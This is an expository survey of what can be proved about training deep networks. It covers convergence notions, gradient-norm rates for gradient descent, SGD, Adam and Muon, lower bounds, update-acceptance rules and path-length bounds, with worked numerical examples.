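# What can be proved about training deep networks: convergence theorems and bounds on accepted updates

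## Training as optimisation, and what counts as a guarantee

Training a neural network means adjusting its *weights*, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a body of data. The *loss* is a single number that measures how poorly they fit, and training reduces it in many small steps. A convergence theorem states that, under given conditions, some quantity in such a procedure, such as the loss, approaches a particular value. Mathematicians have proved many such theorems, but how much an engineer can learn from one about an actual run depends on which quantity converges, what conditions the theorem assumes, and how long the engineer can wait.

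### The loss and the update

Write $w$ for the full list of weights. Engineers split the training data into *minibatches*, small groups of examples, and the loss is the average over them:

$$f(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(w),$$

where $f_i(w)$ is the loss on minibatch $i$. The *gradient* $\nabla f(w)$ lists one slope per weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight goes up. *Gradient descent* moves the weights the opposite way,

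$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla f(w_t),$$

and $\eta$ is the *learning rate*. The distance moved is $\eta$ times the length of the gradient, so at a fixed learning rate the steps shrink as the ground flattens.

Computing the full gradient requires a pass through all the data. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) instead uses the gradient of a single randomly drawn minibatch, which takes less computation and points in the right direction on average. However, an update that lowers the loss on its minibatch may raise the loss on the rest of the data.

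Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced the optimiser that developers now use for many large language models, among them the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek series. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the minibatch gradient $g$ and another, $v$, of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

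The full method also corrects the averages during the first steps. The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, both below 1, control how slowly older gradients lose their influence on the averages, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ cancels the gradient's scale, so multiplying every gradient by a hundred hardly changes the updates. Adam's steps therefore do not shrink merely because the gradients do. Adam keeps the two averages and a step counter from one update to the next, and together these are called the *optimiser state*.

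### Convex and nonconvex

A function of one variable is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. If a network only multiplies its input by a single weight $w$, and is trained on one example whose input and correct answer are both 1, its squared error is $(w-1)^2$. This is a convex parabola whose only minimum is at $w=1$.

Passing the output through a ReLU, a standard component of deep networks that replaces negative numbers with zero, makes the loss *nonconvex*. The loss is unchanged for $w\ge 0$, but for $w<0$ the output is 0 and the loss is 1. The straight line between the points on the graph at $w=-1$ and $w=1$ has height ½ at $w=0$, where the loss is 1, so the graph rises above the line. Sutherland's lecture notes *Optimization* (2024) give this example and one without a ReLU, in which the input is multiplied by two weights in turn.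 The loss is then $(vw-1)^2$, so stacking layers is enough to make it nonconvex.

A *stationary point* is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. For a convex loss, every stationary point is a *global minimum*, meaning that no other weights give a lower loss. For a nonconvex loss, a stationary point may be only a *local minimum*, where no nearby weights give a lower loss. It may also be a maximum or a *saddle*, where the loss decreases in some directions and increases in others.

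### Five meanings of "converged"

Someone who reports that training converged may mean any of these:

1. The loss values approach a limit.
2. The gradient approaches zero.
3. The weights approach a point.
4. The weights approach a local minimum.
5. The weights approach a global minimum.

None of them follows from the ones above it, and losses of one or two variables are enough to show this.

A loss can level off without the gradient vanishing. This happens when gradient descent runs on $f(w)=w^2$, whose gradient is $2w$, from $w=1$ with learning rate 1. The weight alternates between $1$ and $-1$ forever, so the loss is 1 at every step and the gradient always has size 2. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports similar behaviour in ResNet-101, an image classifier, trained on the large ImageNet collection. While the learning rate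 stayed constant, the loss settled and the size of the gradient stayed roughly constant. On the paper's toy model, $100\sin\theta_1\sin\theta_2$, gradient descent settles at a stationary point with learning rate 0.01, but with 0.04 it moves among a few points indefinitely, and only the loss averaged over time has a limit. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) puts "converge" in quotation marks for runs whose loss falls in the long run even though the weights cannot settle at the sharply curved stationary points around them.

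Requiring that the loss never rise does not make the weights settle either, since they fail to settle in the $w^2$ example even though the loss never rises. *GD doesn't make the cut* (2024) reports a ReLU regression experiment in which the loss fell monotonically while the size of the weights kept jumping between two bands. The gap between the bands was of order $10^{-14}$, close to the limit of what double-precision arithmetic can resolve, so the $w^2$ example is better evidence, although the paper rejects a numerical explanation.

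The gradient can tend to zero without the weights converging. Suppose gradient descent on $f(w)=e^{-w}$ starts at $w=0$ with learning rate 1. Each step adds $e^{-w}$ to $w$, and after $t$ steps $w$ is close to $\log t$, which is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. By then each step is only about a millionth long, which could be mistaken for convergence. But $w$ grows without limit, because the steps shrink like $1/t$ and the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ diverges.

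In an example close to ordinary practice, *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss and similar losses on data that a straight boundary separates perfectly. The paper proves that the weights grow like $\log t$ times a fixed vector, that the loss falls like $1/t$, and that no finite stationary point exists. Only the direction of the weights converges, typically with an error that shrinks like $1/\log t$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes late training here as growth in the size of the weights while their direction slowly turns. The loss still approaches its lowest possible value, so the classifier can learn even though its weights never settle.

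Weights can also converge to a point that isn't stationary if the learning rate shrinks too fast. For example, if gradient descent on $w^2$ starts at 1 again and uses learning rates of $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac1{16}$, $\tfrac1{64}$ and so on, the weight converges to about 0.42, where the gradient is about 0.84. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, proves that if the learning rates add up to infinity, any point gradient descent converges to is stationary. Adam can instead fail to converge because its learning rate doesn't shrink to zero. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (2024) proves that in this case, with minibatches of bounded size, Adam's weights do not converge to any point, even on a simple quadratic problem.

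If the weights settle at a stationary point, that point need not be a minimum. In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) use the function $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac14y^4-\tfrac12y^2$, which has minima at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ and a saddle at the origin. A run that starts with $y=0$ keeps $y=0$ and converges to the saddle, but a random start has probability zero of landing on that line. More generally, they prove that with a small enough learning rate and a random start, gradient descent has probability zero of converging to any given *strict* saddle, one where the surface curves downward in some direction. The theorem requires that downward curvature. On $w^3$ with learning rate 0.1, every run that starts between 0 and 3 converges to 0, which is a stationary point but not a minimum, and randomising the start does not help.

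A local minimum can also be a poor solution. If the one-weight ReLU network starts at $w=-0.5$, the gradient is zero and the weight never moves, so the loss stays at 1, whereas at $w=1$ it would be 0. Every point with $w<0$ is a local minimum because no nearby point has a lower loss.

### The parts of a guarantee

A convergence theorem has assumptions, a conclusion and often a rate. One that Sutherland proves shows all of them. Assume that $f$ is convex, that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the weights move ($L$ is the *smoothness constant*), that the learning rate is fixed at $1/L$ or less, and that a minimiser $w^*$ exists. Then after $T$ steps

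$$f(w_T)-f(w^*)\le\frac{\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2}{2\eta T}.$$

From a start 10 units away with $\eta=0.1$, the gap is at most $500/T$, so 50,000 steps bring it to 0.01 or less.

The theorem gives no information about a run that breaks its assumptions. The function $w^2$ has $L=2$, and at learning rate 1.1 each step multiplies $w$ by $-1.2$, so the loss grows without limit even on this simple function. The theorem is hardly more useful when nobody can check its assumptions. Sutherland finds that for a two-layer network the second derivatives of the loss can grow with the first layer's weights, so no single $L$ holds for all weights. Smoothness along the path that training takes would be enough for a descent argument, but nobody knows that path before the run.

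Adam's history shows how much the exact wording of a guarantee can matter. Kingma and Ba assumed convex losses, bounded gradients and a shrinking learning rate, and concluded that Adam's average excess loss over the best fixed weights goes to zero. They stated that the analysis does not cover nonconvex problems, which include the neural networks in their own experiments. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) disproved the theorem by giving one-dimensional convex problems on which Adam's average excess loss does not vanish, and in some of them Adam ends at the worst available point. One such problem exists for every choice of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ with $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$, a range that includes the usual defaults.

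Adam nevertheless continued to work in practice. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explain that the counterexample fixes Adam's settings before constructing a problem on which they fail, whereas an engineer tunes the settings for a given problem. When the problem comes first, they prove convergence without assuming convexity, provided that $\beta_2$ exceeds a threshold that depends on constants of the loss, which an engineer would have to know or estimate. Even then, Adam is only shown to approach stationary points if the minibatch gradients all vanish wherever the full gradient does, and otherwise only a neighbourhood of them.

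### Limits and deadlines

Lee and colleagues' result about saddles describes what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) studied how long escape takes. Near the saddle of $x_1^2-x_2^2$, gradient descent with learning rate ¼ halves $x_1$ at each step and multiplies $x_2$ by 1.5. A run that starts at $x_2=10^{-6}$ needs 35 steps to get a distance of 1 away, and one that starts at $x_2=10^{-12}$ needs 69. Every run that starts with $x_2\neq0$ eventually escapes, but no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them.

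Du and colleagues concede that such close starts are rare in two dimensions, but their main theorem shows that gradient descent can also be slow from an ordinary random start. They construct a smooth function of $d$ variables on which it passes one saddle after another, takes longer at each, and is still far from every local minimum after a number of steps exponential in $d$. With small random perturbations to the weights, the number of steps needed is only polynomial in $d$. Nothing in the proof suggests that network losses resemble this function. But the theorem does show that smoothness and a random start are not enough to guarantee a useful bound on the number of steps plain gradient descent needs.

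Some limit statements are weaker still. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) shows that, for SGD on nonconvex losses with suitably shrinking learning rates, the expected size of the gradient cannot stay above any fixed positive level. This result alone allows the gradient to be large at nearly every step and small only occasionally.

### Keeping or discarding an update

All these theorems need assumptions about the loss because they predict where an optimiser will go. An *acceptance rule* needs no prediction because it tests each update after the optimiser proposes it. The training program measures a *monitored signal* at the new weights, such as the loss on a few examples held out of training, and compares it with a *reference value* from earlier in the run. If the signal exceeds the reference by no more than a set *tolerance*, the program keeps the update. Otherwise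 it performs a *rollback*, discarding the update and restoring the last accepted weights and optimiser state. Restoring only the weights would not be enough for Adam, because its running averages already include the bad gradient and would carry it into the next steps.

*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) tests a simple acceptance rule that compares the average loss on 16 fixed examples (the signal) with a moving average of past accepted measurements (the reference). The paper calls convergence guarantees for nonconvex problems "generally unattainable for modern deep learning systems" and instead proves *bounded degradation*, which means that no accepted update leaves the signal above the reference by more than the rule's tolerance. The proof is short because the rule rejects any update that would break this bound. Older acceptance rules are stricter.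 The Armijo rule, which Weissmann describes, shortens a proposed step until the loss falls by at least a set fraction of what the slope predicts.

Bounded degradation is a *safety property*, meaning that something bad never happens, and any violation would be visible at a specific step. Convergence is a *progress property*. It says that something good eventually happens, so no finite part of a run can refute it unless the claim includes a rate. The ReLU network stuck at $w=-0.5$ shows the difference. Its loss never worsens, so it passes Or's test at every step when the loss is the signal, even though it never learns anything.

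An engineer training one network has a finite budget of steps and a loss whose constants are unknown. A convergence theorem describes where training will end up, under conditions that may not hold. An acceptance rule limits the measured harm, whatever the optimiser does. This section examines what each of them guarantees.

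## Guarantees of a small gradient, and what they cost

Most convergence theorems for nonconvex losses guarantee only that the gradient is small at some step of the run. The proof for gradient descent takes a few lines, does not require convexity, and gives an explicit number of steps.

### From one step to a whole run

A loss $f$ with smoothness constant $L$ is *L-smooth*: for any two settings of the weights $u$ and $w$,

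$$\lVert\nabla f(u)-\nabla f(w)\rVert\le L\,\lVert u-w\rVert.$$

Smoothness limits how far the loss can stray from the straight line that its slope predicts. Suppose the weights move from $w$ to $u$ in a straight line. At a fraction $s$ of the way, the gradient differs from $\nabla f(w)$ by at most $Ls\lVert u-w\rVert$. Multiplying by the distance and adding up along the path, where $s$ averages ½, gives the *descent lemma*:

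$$f(u)\le f(w)+\nabla f(w)\cdot(u-w)+\frac L2\lVert u-w\rVert^2.$$

For a gradient descent step, $u=w_t-\eta\nabla f(w_t)$, and the lemma becomes

$$f(w_{t+1})\le f(w_t)-\eta\Bigl(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\Bigr)\lVert\nabla f(w_t)\rVert^2.$$

The loss falls at every step if $\eta$ is below $2/L$ and the gradient isn't zero. The guaranteed fall is largest at $\eta=1/L$, where it is $\lVert\nabla f(w_t)\rVert^2/2L$.

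The loss can't keep falling by large amounts. Let $\Delta$ be the initial loss minus its infimum, the lowest value that the loss takes or approaches. The falls over $T$ steps add up to at most $\Delta$, and the smallest squared gradient is no larger than the average one, so

$$\min_{t<T}\lVert\nabla f(w_t)\rVert^2\le\frac{2L\Delta}{T}.$$

A gradient of length $\varepsilon$ or less therefore takes at most $2L\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ steps. With $L=10$, $\Delta=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 2 million.

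The bound can be very loose on an easy function. In the earlier example of $e^{-w}$, started at $w=0$ with learning rate 1, both $L$ and $\Delta$ equal 1 on the region the run visits. After a million steps, the bound guarantees a gradient of at most about 0.0014, while the actual gradient is about 0.000001.

### Where the noise enters

Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, carried this argument over to SGD. A minibatch gradient is $\nabla f(w_t)+\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the noise. They assume that the noise averages to zero whatever the current weights are, and that its expected squared length is at most $\sigma^2$ everywhere. With the noisy step, the descent lemma gives

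$$f(w_{t+1})\le f(w_t)-\Bigl(\eta-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\Bigr)\lVert\nabla f(w_t)\rVert^2-(\eta-L\eta^2)\,\nabla f(w_t)\cdot\delta_t+\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2.$$

The term with a single $\delta_t$ averages to zero. The squared term is never negative, so it can't cancel, and it can add up to $L\eta^2\sigma^2/2$ to the expected loss at each step. Summing as before, for a fixed $\eta$ of at most $1/L$, gives

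$$\frac1T\sum_{t<T}\mathbb E\lVert\nabla f(w_t)\rVert^2\le\frac{2\Delta}{\eta T}+L\eta\sigma^2.$$

More steps shrink only the first term. If the noise variance in the worked example is 1, a learning rate of $1/L=0.1$ leaves the second term at 1, and the bound stays above 1 however long the run lasts. The target is $\varepsilon^2=0.0001$. A lower learning rate shrinks the second term but slows the fall of the first, and the best compromise makes $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. The bound is then $2\sqrt{2L\Delta\sigma^2/T}$, which reaches $\varepsilon^2$ after

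$$T=\frac{8L\Delta\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4}$$

steps. That is 80 billion steps at a learning rate of 0.000005, or 10 billion if the constant 8 is ignored. At ten updates a second, 80 billion steps take about 250 years.

Each SGD step takes less computation than a gradient descent step, but the bound for SGD is 80 billion steps, 40,000 times the 2 million for gradient descent. By these two bounds, SGD needs less total computation only if the data fill more than 40,000 minibatches.

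The bound also applies to an average over the run, so it doesn't guarantee a small gradient at the final weights. Ghadimi and Lan's method therefore returns the weights from a randomly chosen step. Picking the step with the smallest gradient would be better, but SGD never computes the exact gradients this would require. Because the bound holds only in expectation, some runs can still miss the target. To ensure that a single run misses with probability at most 1 in 100, their basic argument requires about 10,000 times as many steps. They reduce the number of steps by making several independent runs and keeping the result with the smallest estimated gradient. The main term in the number of steps then grows only logarithmically as the allowed probability of a miss shrinks.

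### Why no method does better on every smooth loss

Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, prove that if a function is only assumed to be smooth, no algorithm can guarantee a small gradient in fewer steps than gradient descent, except by a constant factor. For every algorithm there is an $L$-smooth function on which it needs on the order of $L\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ queries, where a query means evaluating the function and its derivatives at one point. This holds even if the algorithm makes random choices and is given every higher derivative.

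The function links its coordinates in a chain, and all of them start at zero. At the starting point, only the first coordinate has a nonzero slope. Each later coordinate gains one only after the coordinate before it has moved past a threshold, so each query reveals at most one new coordinate. The gradient stays longer than $\varepsilon$ until the last coordinate has moved far enough.

The available fall in loss, $\Delta$, limits the length of the chain. With curvature of at most $L$, a slope of $\varepsilon$ takes a distance of at least $\varepsilon/L$ to flatten out, and over that distance the loss falls by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2/L$. A total fall of $\Delta$ therefore allows about $L\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ coordinates. An algorithm could still guess the hidden directions, so the proof rotates the function at random in a space with many more dimensions, where a guess almost certainly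 misses.

Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, use the same chain and put all the noise on the next coordinate to be discovered. With a small probability $p$, the noisy gradient shows that coordinate's slope multiplied by $1/p$, and otherwise it shows zero. The average is correct, but an algorithm has to wait about $1/p$ queries for each coordinate. The variance of this noise is of order $\varepsilon^2/p$, so a variance limit of $\sigma^2$ allows $p$ to be as small as about $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$. Multiplying the waiting time by the number of coordinates gives

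$$\frac{L\Delta}{\varepsilon^2}\times\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{L\Delta\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4},$$

which matches SGD's rate. Under these assumptions SGD is optimal up to a constant factor.

That constant factor is enormous, however. With the explicit constants in the proof, the lower bound for the worked example is only about 320 noisy queries, while 80 billion are enough for SGD, so the bound doesn't establish that a problem with these values takes billions of steps. It does show that, once the target is small, making it ten times smaller multiplies the worst-case number of noisy gradients by 10,000 and the number of exact ones by 100.

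### What extra smoothness buys

Faster rates need stronger assumptions. One is *mean-squared smoothness*, which limits how quickly the minibatch gradients, and not just their average, can change as the weights change. An algorithm can then evaluate the same minibatch at two settings of the weights and use the difference to correct an older estimate of the gradient. This technique, called *variance reduction*, lowers the count to order $1/\varepsilon^3$, and Arjevani and colleagues prove that no method improves on that rate.

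With exact gradients, gradient methods need only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{7/4}$ queries if the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, also changes at a limited rate, and about $1/\varepsilon^{5/3}$ if the third derivatives do too. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) ruled out only exponents below 12/7 and 8/5, respectively, which left open whether these rates were the best possible. *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhou, 2026) proved that deterministic methods can't improve either exponent, using a construction that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro helped to find. *Matching Lower Bounds for Randomized First-Order Methods in Hessian-Lipschitz Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on which an AI research system did nearly all the work, then proved that random choices don't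 improve the exponent 7/4 either.

The table applies these rates to the worked example, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Here $L_2$, the limit on how fast the Hessian changes, is 1, and the mean-squared smoothness constant $\bar L$ is 10.

| Assumptions | Gradients needed | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Convex and smooth, exact gradients | $\sqrt{L\Delta}/\varepsilon$ | 1,000 |
| Smooth, with a limit on changes in the Hessian, exact gradients | $\Delta L^{1/2}L_2^{1/4}/\varepsilon^{7/4}$ | 100,000 |
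| Smooth, exact gradients | $L\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 million |
| Mean-squared smooth, noisy gradients | $\bar L\Delta\sigma/\varepsilon^3$ | 100 million |
| Smooth, noisy gradients | $L\Delta\sigma^2/\varepsilon^4$ | 10 billion |

Convexity reduces the number of gradient evaluations far more than a smoother Hessian does, but a smoother Hessian also allows a stronger guarantee. *Continuized Nesterov Momentum Achieves the $O(\varepsilon^{-7/4})$ Complexity in Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) cites methods that use only gradients and find *second-order stationary points* with nearly as few evaluations. At such a point the gradient is small and the surface hardly curves downward in any direction, which excludes strict saddles with more than slight downward curvature.

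### What an engineer can take from the bound

Calculating the number of steps from $2L\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ requires $L$ and $\Delta$, and nobody knows either exactly for a real network. $\Delta$ is easier to bound, since common losses such as squared error are never negative and $\Delta$ is therefore at most the initial loss.

The proof requires an upper bound on $L$, which is hard to get. Ghadimi and Lan describe the common practice of estimating $L$ from gradients at a few trial points, but this estimate can be too low because the function may curve more sharply elsewhere. They show that SGD keeps its $1/\sqrt T$ rate even if $L$ is overestimated by a factor of up to $\sqrt T$. An underestimate, however, can raise the learning rate above $2/L$, where the descent argument fails. Sutherland's calculation also showed that a two-layer network may have no finite $L$.

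Even when both constants are known, the guarantee covers only the gradient. A slope of 0.01 that continues for 1,000 units lowers the loss by 10, which is all of $\Delta$ in the worked example, so the initial weights could meet the target before any training. The one-weight ReLU network stuck at $w=-0.5$ has zero gradient, so it meets every target without learning anything.

When the loss is convex, a small gradient helps bound it, because the loss exceeds its minimum by at most the gradient's length times the distance to a minimiser. Bach (2025), in *Optimization in Machine Learning*, a lecture to learning theorists, summarises the guarantees for both SGD and Adam as global in the convex case and local otherwise. Carmon and colleagues point to some nonconvex problems, including certain forms of matrix completion, in which all stationary points of a suitable kind are close to global minima.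 Finding a small gradient can be worth the effort for these problems, but closeness to global minima has to be proved separately for each.

### Curvature that grows with the gradient

The function $w^4$ has no smoothness constant, because its second derivative, $12w^2$, grows without limit. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate can diverge on such a function. Starting from $w=3$ with learning rate 0.1, it moves to $-7.8$, then to about 182, and the iterates keep growing in magnitude.

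*$(L_0,L_1)$-smoothness* is a weaker condition that covers this case. It lets the curvature grow in proportion to the gradient:

$$\lVert\nabla^2 f(w)\rVert\le L_0+L_1\lVert\nabla f(w)\rVert.$$

The function $w^4$ satisfies it with $L_0=16$ and $L_1=1$. The remedy is to take relatively shorter steps where the gradient is large. Tyurin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *LongTails*, give a method for convex losses whose basic gradient step divides the gradient by $4(L_0+L_1\lVert\nabla f\rVert)$, so that this step is never longer than $1/(4L_1)$. From $w=3$ it moves about 0.22 towards the minimum. To bring the loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum from a distance $R$ away, the full method, which adds acceleration, needs on the order of

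$$1+\sqrt{L_0R^2/\varepsilon}+(L_1R)^{2/3}$$

gradients, up to logarithmic factors. Apart from those factors, the cost of a large $L_1$ doesn't grow as the target tightens. AI agents found the method, and the proof checker Lean verified the result. Work on Adam has adopted related assumptions, for instance in *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (2026).

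The condition does not hold for networks in general. It fails for the two-weight network with loss $(vw-1)^2$. Wherever $vw=1$, the loss and the gradient are both zero, but the sharpness is $2(v^2+w^2)$. The sharpness is about 20,000 at $v=100$ and $w=0.01$, and further along the same curve it exceeds any $L_0$. The condition may still hold in the region that a particular run visits, but showing this again requires knowing the path.

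### Losses with kinks

ReLU networks raise a different difficulty, because their losses can have kinks where the gradient jumps. For example, the gradient of $|w|$ is $1$ to the right of zero and $-1$ to the left. Gradient descent from $w=0.05$ with learning rate 0.1 alternates between $0.05$ and $-0.05$ forever. It stays within 0.05 of the minimum, but the gradient has size 1 at every step, so a small gradient can't be guaranteed for losses with kinks.

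*Goldstein stationarity*, introduced in 1977, replaces the gradient at one point with an average of nearby gradients. A point is Goldstein stationary, for a radius $\delta$ and a target $\varepsilon$, if some weighted average of the gradients within distance $\delta$ has length at most $\varepsilon$. Every point closer than $\delta$ to the kink of $|w|$ is Goldstein stationary, because the gradients within that distance include both $1$ and $-1$, which average to zero.

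Recent work on Adam uses a relaxed version that charges for distance instead of fixing a radius. Pang (2026), in *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, defines it as

$$\lVert\nabla f(w)\rVert^{[\rho]}=\inf_{y:\ \mathbb E[y]=w}\Bigl\{\lVert\mathbb E\,\nabla f(y)\rVert+\rho\,\mathbb E\lVert y-w\rVert^2\Bigr\},$$

where $y$ is a random point whose average is $w$, and $\rho$ sets the price of looking far away. For $|w|$ at $w=0.05$, let $y$ be 0.1 or just below zero with equal probability. The gradients cancel and the measure is at most about $0.0025\rho$.

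If the loss is $L$-smooth, the relaxed measure also bounds the ordinary gradient. Moving from $w$ to $y$ changes the gradient by at most $L\lVert y-w\rVert$, so a measure of $\varepsilon$ with $\rho=L^2/\varepsilon$ implies a gradient norm of at most $2\varepsilon$. On a loss with kinks, a small measure implies much less. The measure is small at the minimum of $|w|$, although no nearby point has a small gradient, and it is equally small at the peak of $-|w|$.

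### Rates for Adam

In another Lean-checked proof, Tyurin and colleagues show that, for smooth losses and noise with bounded variance, Adam reaches an expected gradient of length $\varepsilon$ in order $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps. This is the same exponent as SGD's. The result covers the usual form of Adam, which rescales each weight separately, and applies to the weights at a randomly chosen step. It also allows *heavy-tailed* noise, in which very large errors are common enough that the variance may be infinite. If only the $\alpha$-th power of the noise has a finite average, for some $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the exponent 4 becomes $2+\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. At $\alpha=1.5$ it is 5, so a target ten times smaller takes 100,000 times as many steps.

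The known rates are much slower for losses with kinks. Liu (2026), in *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, gives the first for Adam in its original form, including the correction of the running averages in the early steps. The proof assumes that

- the loss has a lower bound;
- each component of the gradient has a bounded size;
- the minibatch gradients are correct on average;
- the noise has a finite average $p$-th power, for some $p$ above 4/3 and at most 2.

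The rate also requires $\beta_1=\beta_2$. With bounded variance, a version of the relaxed measure then falls like $1/T^{2/13}$, so halving it takes about 90 times as many steps. Reaching 0.01 takes on the order of $10^{13}$ steps, ignoring constants.

The theorem also applies to a slightly different procedure from the one engineers run. At each step, this procedure multiplies the learning rate by a new random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the guarantee is for a moving average of the weights at a random step. Liu calls the random scaling a limitation. It appears unavoidable with the present proof technique, and proving a convergence rate for a constant learning rate, or for any practical schedule without randomness, remains an open problem.

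Pang proves the same $1/\varepsilon^{13/2}$ rate for a simplified Adam that divides the whole update by one shared number instead of rescaling each weight. The analysis needs only $\beta_1\le\beta_2$, but it scales the steps at random. Given a suitable radius in advance, the algorithm can cap the length of its updates, which lowers the count to order $1/\varepsilon^{7/2}$, the optimum for this measure. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, the cap reduces $10^{13}$ steps to $10^7$. The exponent 7/2 is below 4, the best for smooth problems, because it omits a factor of $\sqrt\rho$ in the count, not because kinks make the problem easier. Setting $\rho=L^2/\varepsilon$, which recovers an ordinary small gradient, turns that factor into the missing half power of $1/\varepsilon$.

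### Rates for Muon

Muon is an optimiser for weight matrices. It keeps a running average of the gradient matrix, called the *momentum*, and replaces it with a matrix with the same singular directions but every singular value set to 1. Its steps therefore have a fixed size, however small the gradient is.

The descent lemma gives a rate for a stripped-down Muon with exact gradients and no momentum. Let $G$ be the gradient and $r$ the smaller dimension of the matrix. A step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by at least $\eta\lVert G\rVert_*-L\eta^2r/2$, where $\lVert G\rVert_*$, the *nuclear norm*, is the sum of the singular values of $G$. Summing over the run and choosing the best fixed $\eta$ gives

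$$\min_{t<T}\lVert G_t\rVert_*\le\sqrt{\frac{2L\Delta r}{T}}.$$

The number of steps is thus $2L\Delta r/\varepsilon^2$, which is $r$ times that of gradient descent, but the conclusion is stronger because the gradient's nuclear norm is never smaller than its ordinary length. If the learning rate $\eta$ stays fixed as $T$ grows, the bound levels off at $L\eta r/2$ even without noise.

The version of Muon that engineers use is harder to analyse. *Improved Convergence Rates of Muon Optimizer for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) reviews five studies from 2025 and finds that each is limited by strong assumptions or by what it measures.

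*Nonsmooth Optimization via Orthogonalized Momentum* (2026) proves that for every constant momentum setting and every matrix size from two by two upwards, there is a convex function with kinks and bounded slopes on which Muon fails to reach the minimum from almost every starting point. As with the counterexamples to Adam, the function depends on the momentum setting. The paper also proves that Muon converges on general nonconvex losses if the momentum follows a particular schedule and the error in computing the replacement matrix tends to zero. This second result is asymptotic, so it doesn't limit the number of steps.

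## Whether the weights settle: proofs and measurements

A small gradient at one step doesn't prevent the weights from moving a long way afterwards. A proof that they settle has to bound the total distance they cover, and the smoothness of the loss alone doesn't guarantee such a bound. A smooth loss can have a groove that winds around a circle infinitely many times and drops by less on each turn. A run that follows the groove keeps circling, even though its loss converges and its gradient tends to zero.

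### A bound on the length of the path

The *Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality* excludes such grooves. A function $f$ satisfies it if every point $\bar w$ has a neighbourhood in which

$$|f(w)-f(\bar w)|^{\alpha}\le c\,\lVert\nabla f(w)\rVert$$

for some constant $c$ and some exponent $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. Near $\bar w$, the loss can then be flat only where it is already close to $f(\bar w)$. For $w^2$ around zero, the inequality holds with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and $c=\tfrac12$. The flatter function $w^4$ needs $\alpha=\tfrac34$ and $c=\tfrac14$. The function $e^{-1/w^2}$, set to 0 at $w=0$, is smooth but so flat at zero that no exponent works.

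Suppose gradient descent runs with a learning rate $\eta\le 1/L$ and its loss approaches $f(\bar w)$. By the descent lemma, each step lowers the loss by at least $\eta\lVert g_t\rVert^2/2$, where $g_t=\nabla f(w_t)$. The step has length $\eta\lVert g_t\rVert$, so the loss falls by at least $\tfrac12\lVert g_t\rVert$ times the distance moved. If the gradient is tiny, the weights might therefore move far while the loss hardly changes.

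To rule this out, let $e_t=f(w_t)-f(\bar w)$ be the fall that remains, and follow $e_t^{1-\alpha}$ instead of the loss itself. Because $x^{1-\alpha}$ is a concave function of $x$,

$$e_t^{1-\alpha}-e_{t+1}^{1-\alpha}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\frac{e_t-e_{t+1}}{e_t^{\alpha}}\ \ge\ \frac{1-\alpha}{2c}\,\lVert w_{t+1}-w_t\rVert.$$

The second step uses the inequality to replace $e_t^\alpha$ by $c\lVert g_t\rVert$, and the gradient cancels. Adding up over all steps shows that the whole path is no longer than

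$$\frac{2c}{1-\alpha}\,e_0^{1-\alpha}.$$

On $w^2$ this is $2|w_0|$, twice the true distance to the minimum.

The inequality holds only near $\bar w$, so the run must also stay there. If the weights remain in a bounded region, they approach some point again and again. Once the run is close enough to that point and $e_t$ is small enough, the rest of the path is too short to leave the neighbourhood, and the weights converge. Without boundedness, the weights can diverge to infinity even if the inequality holds around every point, as they do in gradient descent on $e^{-w}$.

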